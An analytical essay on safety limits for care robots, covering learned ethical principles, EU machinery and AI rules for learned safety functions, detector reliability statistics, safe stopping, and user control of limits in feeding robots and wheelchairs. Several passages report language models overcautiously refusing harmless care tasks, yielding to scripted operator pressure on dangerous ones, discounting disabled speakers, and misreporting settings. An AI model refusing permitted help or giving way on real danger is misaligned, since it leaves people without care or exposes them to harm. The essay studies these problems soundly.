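An older project, described in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018), derived a readable principle from cases on which ethicists agreed. A case might concern a patient who refuses a dose of medicine, where the ethicists have to weigh respect for her decision against the harm of missing the dose. A program looked for a principle that accounted for the ethicists' verdicts, and the robot used it to choose its behavior.

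The principle comes from data, like a learned policy, but people can read it like a written ban. If the robot reports a missed dose to a nurse, the principle can justify the report, and someone who disagrees can identify the part they object to. A constitution is just as readable, but a language model has to interpret it and may interpret the same rule differently at different times.

Anderson and colleagues ran their eldercare system in simulation and on a physical robot. These tests show that a learned principle can guide a machine, but they provide much less evidence about whether the principle would work for patients whose wishes the ethicists hadn't considered.

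The approach also requires a person or a system to describe each situation in the principle's terms. To apply a principle about respecting a patient's decision, the robot needs information that she has made one. In the walking stick case, most of the difficulty is in establishing that the patient needs the stick and hasn't agreed to lose it. Once that is established, almost anyone could say what the robot should do without training in ethics.

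It also matters who judges the cases. Ethicists may agree that a robot should report a missed dose, while people who have lived under constant supervision might disagree. A project that used the same method but learned from the second group's verdicts could arrive at a different principle.

### Judging a command and touching a person

The writer of a scenario has already picked out the relevant facts, but a robot in a bedroom has to find them, and they can change while it works. "Help me into my cardigan" is a harmless command, so a model that checks only the command will approve it every time. The reasons to stop come later, when the sleeve catches or the woman being dressed says no.

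Current models seem poor at refusing a task once they have started it. Of 214 refusals on the real robot in Edward Sun and colleagues' study, only 12 came after the task had started. In 11 of those, the warning sign had been readable in the first camera image. The researchers suggest that models check for harm once at the start and rarely again. A model that treated consent the same way would ask before dressing someone but miss it if she later withdrew her consent.

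Speed is also a problem. In the two seconds that E2-CARE's language model takes to write its rules, a gripper moving at only 10 cm per second travels 20 cm, enough to go from the upper arm to the neck. Faster models will shorten this delay, but for now a language model is better suited to deciding whether the robot should begin a task, while a force limit or a shield acts during contact.

*Robots and AI are not one moral category* argues that because a robot's failure can injure someone immediately, robots need fail-safe design and a person who can step in quickly, in addition to the checks that would be enough for software that only gives advice. Neither of the 2026 tests had a robot touch a person, so a good score would be a reason to start supervised trials of a care robot, but not to leave it alone with someone.

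### When refusing overrides the user

Azeem and colleagues treat the refusal of an acceptable task as safe, though undesirable, because the robot does nothing. That is reasonable when the user can do the task herself. But if she can't reach her walking stick, a robot that refuses to fetch it can leave her unable to get up. Under their standard, a system is unsafe if it approves even one harmful task, so a robot that refused every command would meet the standard.

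A robot's refusal can leave a person worse off than before it arrived if her family has used it to replace a carer's visits, because there may be nobody else to ask. Human carers also decline requests, but she can argue with them or ask a different one. A human carer's excessive caution also affects only a few people, whereas a model's affects everyone who owns the robot.

Alt measured this kind of error by giving the models harmless versions of each task, and the safest models showed signs of overcaution. He counted stopping to ask the operator as a failure to complete the harmless task. Having to confirm every request is a real burden for someone who speaks slowly or uses a device to spell out words, so this scoring is defensible even though a question is often the best response to a doubtful command.

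His tests of persistence are harder to apply to care. When a model declined a dangerous task, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times, first with reassurance and then by claiming the authority to decide. The models gave way about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat, and Alt rightly counted giving way as a failure because the danger hadn't changed. With the walking stick, what someone says can change what the robot should do. It should move the stick if the owner says "it's my stick, put it by the window", but if her son says "I'm in charge of her care, put it by the window", it should still check with her.

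The robot therefore has to identify who is speaking and give that person's words the right weight. In another of Azeem and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5, an older model, was asked how far a factory robot should trust different people as partners. It assigned low trust to people described as blind, mute or paralysed. Taking instructions at home is a different task, but a care robot with the same bias might listen to the visitor over the woman who owns the stick.

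The amount of help people want also changes from moment to moment. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots*, describes how visitors with little or no sight explored a museum with a robot guide and kept deciding when to follow it and when to act on their own. A setting that a care team fills in once a month would miss most of these decisions.

A standing permission could spare the user some of the questions. She might tell the robot once that her stick goes by the window at mealtimes, and the robot would bring it back whenever she asked. Returning the stick on request needs no ethical judgement, so engineers could write this as a fixed rule. The language model would then handle only the less familiar requests.

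The hardest requests are for help with something that puts the user herself at risk. One of the published ASIMOV examples describes a 68-year-old woman who is about to climb on a chair to reach the top shelf of her closet. The question is whether standing on the very edge of the chair is undesirable. Most people would say it is, but that doesn't settle whether a robot should refuse to bring her the chair. Sorell and Draper would leave that choice to her if she understands the risk. The generated constitution with the rule about consent begins with an instruction to always prioritise human safety and well-being, which a model could read as a reason not to bring her the chair, even though she has asked for it.

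## Do the rules let a learned component do the protecting?

A fixed rule such as "stop if a person is within 30 cm", however simple, is only as reliable as the detector that finds the person. In a cluttered bedroom, that detector will probably be a neural network trained on pictures of people. If the network misses someone under a blanket, the robot won't stop.

Even a very accurate detector can fall far short of the reliability engineers expect of a safety function. If it misses one approach in 1,000, and someone comes within 30 cm of the robot 50 times in an eight-hour day, the robot fails to stop about once every 20 days, or 6,250 times per million hours of operation. Performance level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, so the detector could miss no more than about one approach in six million.

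European law will allow manufacturers to rely on a learned detector, but usually only if an outside organisation examines it. There is no agreed way to prove that the detector is reliable enough.

### Who has to check it

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers of most machines can check their own designs against its safety requirements. But they must involve a notified body, an independent testing organisation authorised by a government, if machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. This requirement covers safety components sold separately and systems built into a machine.

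A dressing robot as a whole isn't on the regulation's list of machines that need special assessment, but some of its parts might be.

| Part of the robot | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Fixed force limit built into the robot | The manufacturer |
| Conventional person detector, sold separately as a safety device | The manufacturer, if it follows EU-recognised standards covering every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
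| Learned detector that triggers a stop, if it counts as self-evolving | A notified body |
| Learned policy that moves the arm but has no safety function | The manufacturer |
| Learned policy that the manufacturer relies on to limit force, if it counts as self-evolving | A notified body |

The last two rows could describe the same learned policy. If the manufacturer counts the policy's gentleness as protection, a notified body has to examine the policy. If a separate force limit provides the protection and the gentleness is only for comfort, the manufacturer can assess the policy without a notified body. That is reasonable as long as the force limit is adequate, but it gives manufacturers a reason to describe learned constraints as comfort features.

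When a learned system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). This keeps the cost down, but some dangers arise from how the system and the rest of the machine work together. A detector that takes 0.2 seconds to find a person may be fast enough for one robot arm but too slow for another that takes longer to brake. The manufacturer remains responsible for assessing the complete robot.

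The regulation also forbids a self-evolving control system from taking the robot beyond its defined task and movement space, and a robot may not change its own safety settings if the change could create a hazard. A dressing robot that learned to finish sooner by pulling harder would not be allowed to raise its own force limit. The manufacturer must also enable the robot to record data on safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. These records could show why a robot failed to stop, but the law requires them only so that authorities can check compliance, and it doesn't give an injured woman's family access to them.

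The regulation's section on ergonomics comes closest to banning a machine from continuing after a refusal. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt self-evolving machines to respond appropriately to people's words, gestures, facial expressions and movements. The regulation doesn't include a test for this. The section is also about the machine's "operator", meaning someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves it. A woman who starts the dressing robot herself is an operator, but she may not be one if her carer starts it.

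### Is a trained network "self-evolving"?

Most manufacturers would train a person detector, freeze it and install the same version in every robot. It isn't clear whether the regulation treats a frozen network as self-evolving. The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" suggests that it doesn't, because the network never changes after sale. The regulation's references to a machine's "learning phase" and "intended evolution" also suggest that the drafters were thinking of machines that keep learning.

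The testing company Intertek (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that the network evolved during training and that its later behavior reflects this, so most machine-learning components would probably fall under the stricter rules. The regulation's criteria for mandatory outside assessment give this some support, because one of them is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and freezing a network doesn't remove that uncertainty.

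The dispute may not matter yet for a person detector sold separately. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, noted in draft minutes that even if such a detector isn't self-evolving, its manufacturer can assess it without a notified body only by fully applying EU-recognised standards that cover all the requirements. No such standards on AI are available under the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), so the manufacturer would probably need a notified body on either reading. The dispute matters more for a detector built into the robot, which the manufacturer could assess alone if frozen networks don't count as self-evolving.

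Four European industry associations called the wording unclear and asked for a delay of at least 24 months, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that outside assessment was crucial for AI-based safety functions. By March 2026 the associations had dropped their request for a delay without giving a reason. The Commission's official guide may settle what the wording means, but it won't be legally binding. As of 11 November 2026, its editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

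### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act would have added its own rules for high-risk AI in machinery. On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped most of the Act from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. The rule on data could matter most in care, because it requires training data to represent the people the system will be used on. A detector trained only on healthy young adults would be hard to justify under that rule. But the Machinery Regulation could apply for about 18 months before these requirements are added to it.

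In the meantime, manufacturers may use recognised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the machinery requirements on high-risk AI, according to the amended text in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. This helps only once such standards exist, and the Omnibus cites their delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that provides only assistance, automation or convenience has no safety function. However, the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety. A dressing policy could be a safety component even if its manufacturer describes it as automation, because a bad movement could injure the person's neck.

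### Medical devices, household robots and UL 3300

Medical devices follow different rules. The Machinery Regulation does not apply to risks that more specific EU law covers. From 2 August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply directly to a medical device if it needs outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the device itself. In Europe, manufacturers assess most devices in the lowest risk class themselves. A simple feeding arm with a learned mouth detector might therefore get less outside scrutiny as a medical device than a similar arm sold as a household aid.

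Some household robots may also fall outside the Machinery Regulation, which excludes household appliances that come under the EU's electrical or radio equipment laws. A humanoid sold for tidying and laundry might count as such an appliance, but a manufacturer would find it harder to argue this for a robot that lifts people out of bed.

In the United States, a manufacturer can have a robot certified to UL 3300, a safety standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. A retailer or insurer might insist on certification. But the standard isn't a law, and no general federal rule requires an outside assessor to approve the person detector in a non-medical home robot before sale.

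### What the engineering guidance accepts

A notified body still needs a way to judge a learned safety function. The main international guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It is a technical report, so it offers methods but sets no binding requirements. It notes that established safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid its use.

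The guidance sorts AI by how a safety system uses it. For a dressing robot, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety system, with automated decisions possible | A network finds the neck and triggers a stop |
| A2 | In a safety system, without automated decisions | A network checks whether the camera is dirty |
| B1 and B2 | Only during development | A learned simulator helps engineers choose a fixed force limit |
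| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A gentle policy makes the force limit trigger less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A language model talks about the weather |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II technology can't fully meet them, but developers can identify additional methods that give it the properties it needs. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

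A safety function can use Class I technology under existing standards, and Class II technology with suitable additional requirements. Class III technology is unsuitable. A network that finds people is probably Class II at best, because nobody can completely specify what a person looks like from every angle or under a blanket. Its developers would have to justify their choice of tests, limits and monitoring for their robot.

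A learned constraint fits most easily into level C, which includes AI that further reduces a risk that would still be acceptable if the AI failed. The guidance covers only protective functions, so it has no method for treating a policy's learned gentleness as inherently safe design, the first step in reducing risk.

ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440. Its first part sets requirements for using AI inside safety functions, putting conventional safety functions around AI, and using AI to develop safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

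### Three million hours

The most direct way to prove that a detector is reliable is to run it and count its failures. If dangerous failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT).

For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the chance of no failures in T hours at rate λ must be no more than 5%, so T must be at least ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ. For level d, λ is one per million hours, so the test takes about three million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots running 8 hours a day would need 375 days. One failure would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours, or 593 days. Level e would take 30 million failure-free hours, more than ten years for the same fleet.

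A conventional force limit doesn't need a trial like this because its sensors and relays, unlike a new neural network, have a record of use in other machines. The designer can calculate the limit's failure rate from how often those parts have failed and how well the system detects its own faults.

Three million hours may also be less evidence than it seems. If each robot spends most of the day parked, its detector rarely has to recognise someone during dressing. Suppose each of the 1,000 robots dresses someone twice a day for two minutes at a time. The fleet would then accumulate only about 67 hours of dressing a day and take 123 years to reach three million.

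The formula also assumes that failures are random. A worn relay may fail on any day, but a frozen network given the same picture will normally make the same mistake every time. If it can't recognise one woman in her patterned dressing gown, it may miss her every morning while working perfectly in 999 other homes. The test hours therefore have to cover the bodies, clothes, equipment and rooms that the robot will encounter. Someone also has to notice the misses, because a detector that fails to see a person doesn't record that anyone was there.

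Retraining may restart the count, because the earlier hours tested a different network. ISO/IEC's guidance warns that continuous improvement undermines verification as a system's behavior moves away from what engineers tested. If the manufacturer updates the network every 30 days, the fleet collects only 240,000 hours on each version. Even if no failures occur in those hours, they show only that the failure rate is below about 12.5 per million hours, which is enough for level a but not level b.

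Engineers can recover some of this evidence more easily for a detector than for a policy. They can replay stored camera recordings through the new version of a detector and count what it misses, as long as they haven't trained it on those recordings. Replay is much weaker evidence for a policy, because a different movement at the start would change what the camera saw afterwards. This is a practical reason to use learning to recognise a hazard and a fixed rule to decide how the robot responds.

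### Relying less on the network

Adding a simple sensor that fails for different reasons can reduce the evidence needed about the network. Suppose the arm also has a touch-sensitive cover, which misses one contact in 1,000. If its misses are independent of the camera's, both fail in one approach in a million. At 50 approaches a day, that is about six failures per million hours, compared with 6,250 for the camera alone. The lower rate is still only good enough for level b.

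The manufacturer would also have to show that the camera and the cover fail independently. A thick blanket could hide a person from the camera and cushion the contact so much that the cover doesn't detect it. The cover also responds only after the robot has touched someone, which is too late for a rule meant to stop the robot 30 cm away.

Another approach lets the learned component make the robot only more cautious. For example, a fixed mechanism could cap the pull at 15 newtons, while a network that recognises fragile skin or a caught elbow could lower the cap to 8 but never raise it above 15. If the network fails, the 15-newton cap still applies. By contrast, the learned predictions in Thumm and colleagues' camera-based shield shrink the area the robot has to avoid, so a wrong prediction can leave a person with less protection than the fixed assumption about human speed would have given.

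This approach doesn't prove that the fixed cap is safe by itself. If 15 newtons is too much for someone's skin, that person still depends on the network for protection, so its reliability becomes critical again. Using less force also isn't always safer, for example in the middle of a lift.

The legal status of such a network is also uncertain. The guidance would probably put it in level C, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase risk. A network that lowers the force limit for fragile skin seems to fit that definition, even with a fixed cap behind it. A manufacturer might therefore still need a notified body for a feature that can only lower the force, and could leave it out.

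Designers can also add a monitor that checks the network while it runs and switches the robot to a simpler behavior when something looks wrong. The monitor might detect that the camera image is unlike the training data, or that the network's estimate of the neck's position has jumped by 30 cm between frames. The arm could then slow down or ease the sleeve back under a fixed program.

The monitor can make mistakes too. It may catch unfamiliar images but miss an ordinary-looking one in which the network classifies a shoulder as a cushion with high confidence. If the monitor is a neural network and the robot depends on it for safety, the manufacturer has to prove that a second learned component is reliable. The manufacturer also has to show that the robot switches to its fallback in time and that the fallback is safe at every stage of the task.

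Monitoring could still help collect the missing evidence. The robot could log a miss whenever its touch-sensitive cover registers a person the camera network didn't detect. The manufacturer would learn much more about frail users from a year of these logs from 1,000 homes than from tests on students, although the logs would omit cases where the cover also missed the person. But the people in those homes would meanwhile be living with an unproven detector, so the robot's other protections would have to be good enough without it.

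## What do fixed limits cost the person being helped?

The protections needed to compensate for an unproven detector mostly work by making the robot stop, slow down or refuse. A factory loses some production as a result, but in care, the person being helped may be left hanging above her bed, stuck short of the dinner table, or waiting for someone to restart her meal.

### When stopping is dangerous

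A robot that stops while lifting someone can hurt her by dropping her if its joints go slack, or by leaving her hanging until somebody comes if its brakes lock, with her weight on whichever parts of her body the arms are touching. She is safe only when she is sitting or lying on something that will hold her without the robot, so the right response to most faults is to lower her slowly onto the nearest bed or chair. Lowering takes little power, because gravity pulls her down and the brakes only have to release gradually. Conventional patient hoists usually have an emergency lowering control for the same reason.

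If the robot stops halfway between the bed and the chair, though, it may leave her suspended above the floor. It should therefore check its battery, sensors and route before lifting her off the mattress, while stopping is still harmless.

A spoon stopped in the mouth is harder to plan for. The diner may cough, bite down or have a spasm, and a stiff, stopped arm will hold the spoon still while her head moves against it. The spoon is safe when it is clear of her face. To get it there, the arm should first loosen so that she can push it aside, then back out along the path it came in on once she has let go of the spoon.

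*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding system from Cornell University that works partly this way. When it places food inside the mouth, its controller lets the user push the arm away with very little force. The fork's holder also has a weak point that snaps under excessive force, disconnecting the robot from whatever is in the mouth. The weak point needs no sensor, software or power, but when it snaps, it leaves a loose fork tip in the mouth of someone who may not be able to use their hands, so a helper still has to be nearby.

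Cutting the power to a two-legged robot is dangerous because the robot can fall on someone. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, warn that a humanoid weighing 60 kg or more is likely to fall after a catastrophic failure and trap anyone or anything beneath it, including toddlers and elderly people. They put the average weight of current models at 66 kg. If the centre of mass of such a robot drops by 70 cm, the fall releases about 450 joules. Only part of that energy would reach a person underneath, but Thumm and colleagues' shield allowed only 1.6 joules for a blunt blow to the chest.

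The safe state for a humanoid is kneeling or sitting on the floor with nobody under it. If it is holding someone, it has to put them down first. Both actions require working motors, sensors and balance software, so its emergency stop has to start a controlled descent on backup power. If the balance software fails, the robot can't reach a safe state, and only distance protects the person. For a robot that leans over beds, a wheeled base is probably better protection than any stop function.

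Power failures happen in trials. The arm in the FEAST study fell while switching controllers after giving a man a drink, possibly because its voltage dropped too low. The researchers abandoned another of his meals after a similar fall, which they suspect began with interference between a router and a power supply. They report that the robot remained safe, and they tested it thoroughly before continuing.

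### Wheelchairs that stop or steer for the driver

A powered wheelchair is an easier case, because a stationary chair seldom hurts anyone indoors. But stopping it takes away the driver's control over where she goes.

Many care homes don't let residents with cognitive impairments drive powered wheelchairs, in case they hit someone, and others screen drivers first. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) reports that about 65% of older adults in Canadian institutions have such impairments. A chair that prevents collisions could be the only powered chair these residents are allowed to drive.

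An earlier study by the same Toronto group, *Evaluation of a Contact Sensor Skirt for an Anti-Collision Power Wheelchair* (Holliday, Fernie and colleagues, 2011), tested a chair with a pressure-sensitive skirt that stopped it on contact. Six nursing home residents with mild dementia had 12 one-hour training sessions, and those who did well enough could go on using the chair. It stopped before any serious collision, but bumps in the floor also set it off, and it missed objects above the skirt. One resident's mobility and well-being improved. Another disliked the chair's slow speed and bulk. The other four were not suited to longer use.

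The later chair used a camera to detect obstacles. When one was within 70 cm, the chair blocked movement in that direction only, so the driver could still turn away. If the chair stayed blocked for about two seconds, a recorded voice suggested which way to turn. In tests without residents, the chair stopped for all 100 obstacles, including a walking cane and a person stepping into its path, and never stopped when nothing was there. It was moving at only 0.16 metres per second, or about 10 metres a minute.

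How and colleagues then enrolled five residents of a long-term care home. Three withdrew because of scheduling, lack of interest or an unrelated health problem. The other two drove an obstacle course with foam walls ten times each, on different days, five times with the system and five without.

The first driver, aged 69, had a mild impairment, scoring 25 out of 30 on a standard screening test. This driver made one of ten right turns without a collision when the system was off, and all ten when it was on. The second, aged 62, had a moderate impairment, scoring 13, and completed seven of ten straight runs without a collision when the system was off, and all ten when it was on. Both had fewer collisions with the system but still had some, partly because the camera didn't cover the area to the side or behind.

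Both drivers rated the chair safer with the system and found driving less demanding. Neither completed the course faster, and the second driver was slower at first. They followed the voice's suggestions 76% and 56% of the time, so they seem to have accepted being stopped more easily than being told where to go. Because there were only two drivers, the results are evidence that such a chair can help somebody, but not of how many people it would help.

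The stopping distance causes a problem that doesn't show up on an obstacle course. The camera sat 30 cm behind the footrests, so the chair stopped with its footrests about 40 cm from whatever was in front of it. A resident could drive herself to the dining room and then be unable to pull up to the table. How and colleagues list docking at a table, getting into bed and passing through doorways as situations that later versions should handle.

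After a stop, the driver also has to work out how to get away from the obstacle, which may be the hardest part for someone with dementia. How and colleagues summarise a trial of CARMEN, a chair that can steer as well as stop. Eighteen adults with physical or cognitive disabilities drove it round a household course. Some couldn't finish when the chair only prevented collisions, but everyone finished when it blended its steering with theirs. Shared steering tended to be less efficient for the drivers with high cognitive ability, who may have been steering against it.

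The same assistance can make driving possible for one person and get in another's way. Without a chair that can overrule her, a resident whose care home has refused her a powered chair often has to be pushed by somebody else. A competent driver can already drive herself, so an unwanted stop is a loss to her, and in some countries it may also count as a restraint. A manufacturer therefore can't suit both people with one setting.

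Wheelchair drivers with cognitive impairments may also want to keep some control. In *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment* (Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues, 2016), older adults tried a mock intelligent wheelchair with three levels of user control. Participants wanted to stay involved in driving, deciding where to go, or both, but they also named situations in which they would like the chair to drive itself.

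A newer trial, *SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021), compared collisions with and without an infrared anti-collision module on three circuits of increasing difficulty. Unlike the earlier group, its participants had neurological disabilities but already drove powered chairs, so the trial can't show what a limit does for people who have been refused a chair.

### Feeding robots in homes and offices

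Feeding robots give better evidence about who controls a limit, because their users have eaten whole meals with them outside the laboratory. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes an early example, which eight disabled people tested in a laboratory and one man with quadriplegia used in his own home.

Two later studies went further. In Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues' *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025), the robot arm brings food close to the mouth and the user leans in to take it. FEAST can also put food inside the mouth, hold a drink and bring a cloth for wiping. Both teams worked with "community researchers", disabled people who helped design the robots and co-authored the papers.

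| | Nanavati and colleagues | Jenamani and colleagues (FEAST) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Five participants and one community researcher on campus, then the same researcher at home | Two community researchers at home |
| Meals | One each on campus, then ten in five days at home | Three each, over four days |
| Force protection | Stops at 1 newton near the face, around 50 when picking up food and 4 otherwise | Force thresholds when picking up food, a fork that snaps off, and an arm that yields inside the mouth |
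| Who can stop it | The user | The user or an experimenter |
| Who can continue | The user, through an app | The user can retry or choose another action, and experimenters deal with faults |
| What users can change | The arm's waiting positions, its distance from the mouth, its speed near the face and whether it waits for confirmation | Speed, distance, timing, signals, prompts and how far food is dipped, within preset ranges |
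| Times researchers stepped in | 24 in the six campus meals | 18 in six meals |

The force limits in the first study show how much a sensible limit depends on what the robot is doing. Near the face, the fork stops at one newton, a light touch about equal to the weight of a small apple. The same fork needs a limit around 50 times higher to pierce a piece of chicken. Each limit is fixed, but the robot has to apply the right one at each stage.

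Nanavati and colleagues don't count stops caused by the force limits separately from other problems. Across the six campus meals, users dealt with 47 problems themselves, such as missed bites and mistaken taps on the app, and researchers had to handle another 24. One man accounted for 22 of the 47 because pop-ups kept covering his screen.

Being able to continue matters as much as being able to stop. Users could pause the arm at any time, then choose to carry on, go back or steer it by hand. Nanavati and colleagues' comparison of feeding robots lists two that a user can stop but not restart. A diner who pauses either one to cough may have to wait for someone else to restart it before she can finish eating.

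At home, the community researcher, a 43-year-old man with quadriplegia, sometimes found that the robot would not move towards the plate because every route it had planned would have turned a joint past its limit. He either steered the arm to a better starting position or picked up the food under manual control. When the robot had trouble finding his face, he didn't want it approaching his eyes by itself, so he chose a waiting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth, and fed himself by pressing one button. The force limits applied to all the arm's controllers, so he could bypass the route planner without losing protection against a hard push.

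FEAST's users change settings by speaking or typing. A language model turns the request into changes to named settings, and a separate program rejects any value outside the range the designers chose. A user can also add a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retreat from certain tested positions, but no other kind of movement. The language model sometimes got requests wrong. When one woman asked to confirm the end of each sip with a button, the model applied the change to the fork and the face wipe as well, and she needed several more attempts to correct it. Because the ranges were fixed, these mistakes were annoying rather than dangerous.

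But the ranges were sometimes wrong for her too. She has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to take a bite, and the robot would come no closer than 7 cm. An experimenter lowered this safety limit to 6 cm during her first meal, which the researchers describe as necessary for her. She couldn't have changed the limit herself, so if she had been alone, she might not have been able to eat with the robot.

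She also had trouble with a timer that started the next bite automatically. At a meal with company, she set it to 100 seconds and still watched the countdown instead of following the conversation. She said she would set it much longer next time, but the published range for one of FEAST's timers ends at 100 seconds. A longer wait would pose no obvious danger.

A user also needs to know what the limit is. An occupational therapist who tested FEAST asked it to bring the face wipe to 3 cm, and it refused. When the therapist asked how close it could come, it answered 15 cm. In the earlier home trial, it had reported moving the wipe to "0.07 units", which presumably means 7 cm. A language model writes these explanations, and Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge that the model can make things up.

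### How much control do users want?

In 2020, Bhattacharjee and colleagues published *Is more autonomy always better?*, a study of people with mobility impairments. "Autonomy" here means how much the robot does by itself. Their robot is one of the two that Nanavati and colleagues list as having a stop but no restart. Both later teams also use a benchmark from this study, that a robot is good enough for practical use if it picks up food successfully 80% of the time. Users evidently accept a fair number of failures, which makes it more important that they can recover from one without help.

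Before building FEAST, Jenamani and colleagues interviewed 21 people who need care, including their two community researchers, and found that they wanted different things. One disliked pressing a switch and then waiting, because it felt like losing control. Another wanted the robot to choose the next bite during social meals, so as not to have to think about it. One wanted the arm to move as fast as it could until it came near the head, while another, who has a breathing tube in the neck, has to eat slowly. No single speed limit would suit both. The interviews produced 46 types of request, of which FEAST can meet 36.

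Preferences also depend on the occasion. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) points out that a robot at a shared table has to fit in with the conversation as well as help with the food. For meals with other people, FEAST's second user created his own signal, holding his mouth open for five seconds, so the robot wouldn't react when he talked. The first user kept the standard open-mouth signal because she found the robot responded only when she opened her mouth very wide.

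More control can also be a burden. Nanavati and colleagues worked with a home user who liked being able to adjust where the arm waited. But when they discussed letting him describe the obstacles around him to the robot, he asked them to automate that step completely. He also thought that if the robot took too long to set up, his carers would reasonably decide to feed him themselves.

Other concerns have little to do with force, since a robot can stay within every force limit and still spill soup on someone. When Rainbolt and Sathanur (2026) asked users about spoon-feeding, the users mentioned the amount of food on the spoon, how the robot handles it and whether it travels safely.

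Most users in the two home studies felt more in control with the robot than when a person fed them. Both FEAST users said so, as did participants in the campus meals. But these users could describe what they wanted and operate an app. Jenamani and colleagues recruited interview participants aged 20 to 62, and Nanavati and colleagues' users were 42 to 62. Neither study was designed to test whether someone with dementia could manage the same controls safely.

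### Who should be able to relax a limit?

The case for letting users relax a limit is strongest when the risk is theirs and they know more about it than the designer. The woman who needed the fork at 6 cm knew how far she could lean. A limit that gets in the way at every meal also gives people a reason to work around it or stop using the robot, and in either case the limit no longer protects them.

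The argument for keeping limits fixed concerns two groups of people. Some can't judge the risk, and others may not notice that they can't. In the wheelchair study by How and colleagues, the second driver, who had the more severe impairment, rated the wheelchair 4.9 out of 5 both with and without collision protection, despite colliding more often without it. Other people can judge the risk but are under pressure. One carer in Nanavati and colleagues' study said that when the user was in a rush, there was no time to set up the robot. A hurried carer could also ask someone to let the robot feed them faster, and a person who depends on that carer for everything else may find it hard to say no.

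Both groups are a reason to consider the worst a given setting could do, but not to stop everyone from changing anything. Moving a fork from 7 cm to 6 cm adds a slight risk for the user alone. Turning off a wheelchair's collision protection puts everyone in the corridor at risk, and the driver can't accept that risk on their behalf.

*Tiered limits* build this distinction into the robot. The user can change some settings freely and others within a range, and can't change a few at all. FEAST works this way, and Wu and colleagues' filter similarly relaxes preferences but never its hard limits. This is the easiest design to test, because engineers can check the extremes of each range in advance. It is difficult, though, to decide which tier each setting belongs in. The user couldn't change FEAST's 7 cm limit, although it turned out to be more a matter of fit than of safety.

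*Adjustment by a clinician* lets someone who has met the user set the range. An occupational therapist could watch a woman eat, see how far she can lean and how she reacts to a cough, and set the limits to match. In two wheelchair projects with disabled children, which How and colleagues also summarise, trainers similarly reduced the chair's help as the children improved. In one project, three of the four children learned at least three driving skills. For people with dementia or multiple sclerosis, the help would often have to increase as their abilities declined, as one of FEAST's interviewees pointed out about their own condition.

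Relying on a clinician to adjust the limits can cause delays. The FEAST user got her extra centimetre during the meal because an experimenter was in the room. If she had needed an appointment, she could have waited weeks. A clinician worried about blame may also choose the most cautious setting, leaving the user restricted by the clinician's caution instead of the designer's.

*Timed override* relaxes a limit briefly and then restores it. There appear to be no published trials of this in care robots, but it would suit the wheelchair that can't reach the table. The driver could hold a button to creep forward at very low speed for 20 seconds, after which the normal stopping distance would return automatically, so nobody would have to remember to restore it.

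A time-limited override suits feeding less well. One participant in Nanavati and colleagues' study took 30 bites in a meal, so an override that lasted for one bite would need 30 confirmations, while one that lasted for the whole meal would hardly differ from a permanent setting. A time limit also gives little protection against pressure from others, because a relative who can persuade someone to press the button once can do so again.

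*A remote helper* could look through the robot's camera and decide whether it should go on. This could help people who can't judge a risk themselves, and it gives someone under pressure an outsider to appeal to. But in the campus meals, researchers stepped in 24 times to fix problems users couldn't solve themselves, and 15 of those fixes were physical, such as moving the plate or straightening the fork in the gripper. A remote helper could have dealt with nine at most. The connection can also fail, as FEAST's web interface repeatedly did, and few people would want a stranger watching them being washed. A remote helper is best used to approve an unusual action before the robot touches anyone. Once a spoon is in someone's mouth, the robot has to be able to withdraw it without waiting for approval.

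These designs work better together. A clinician could set the range, the user could move freely within it, and a timed override could allow occasional exceptions at a doorway or table. None of these adjustments would change the force limit or the protection of other people.

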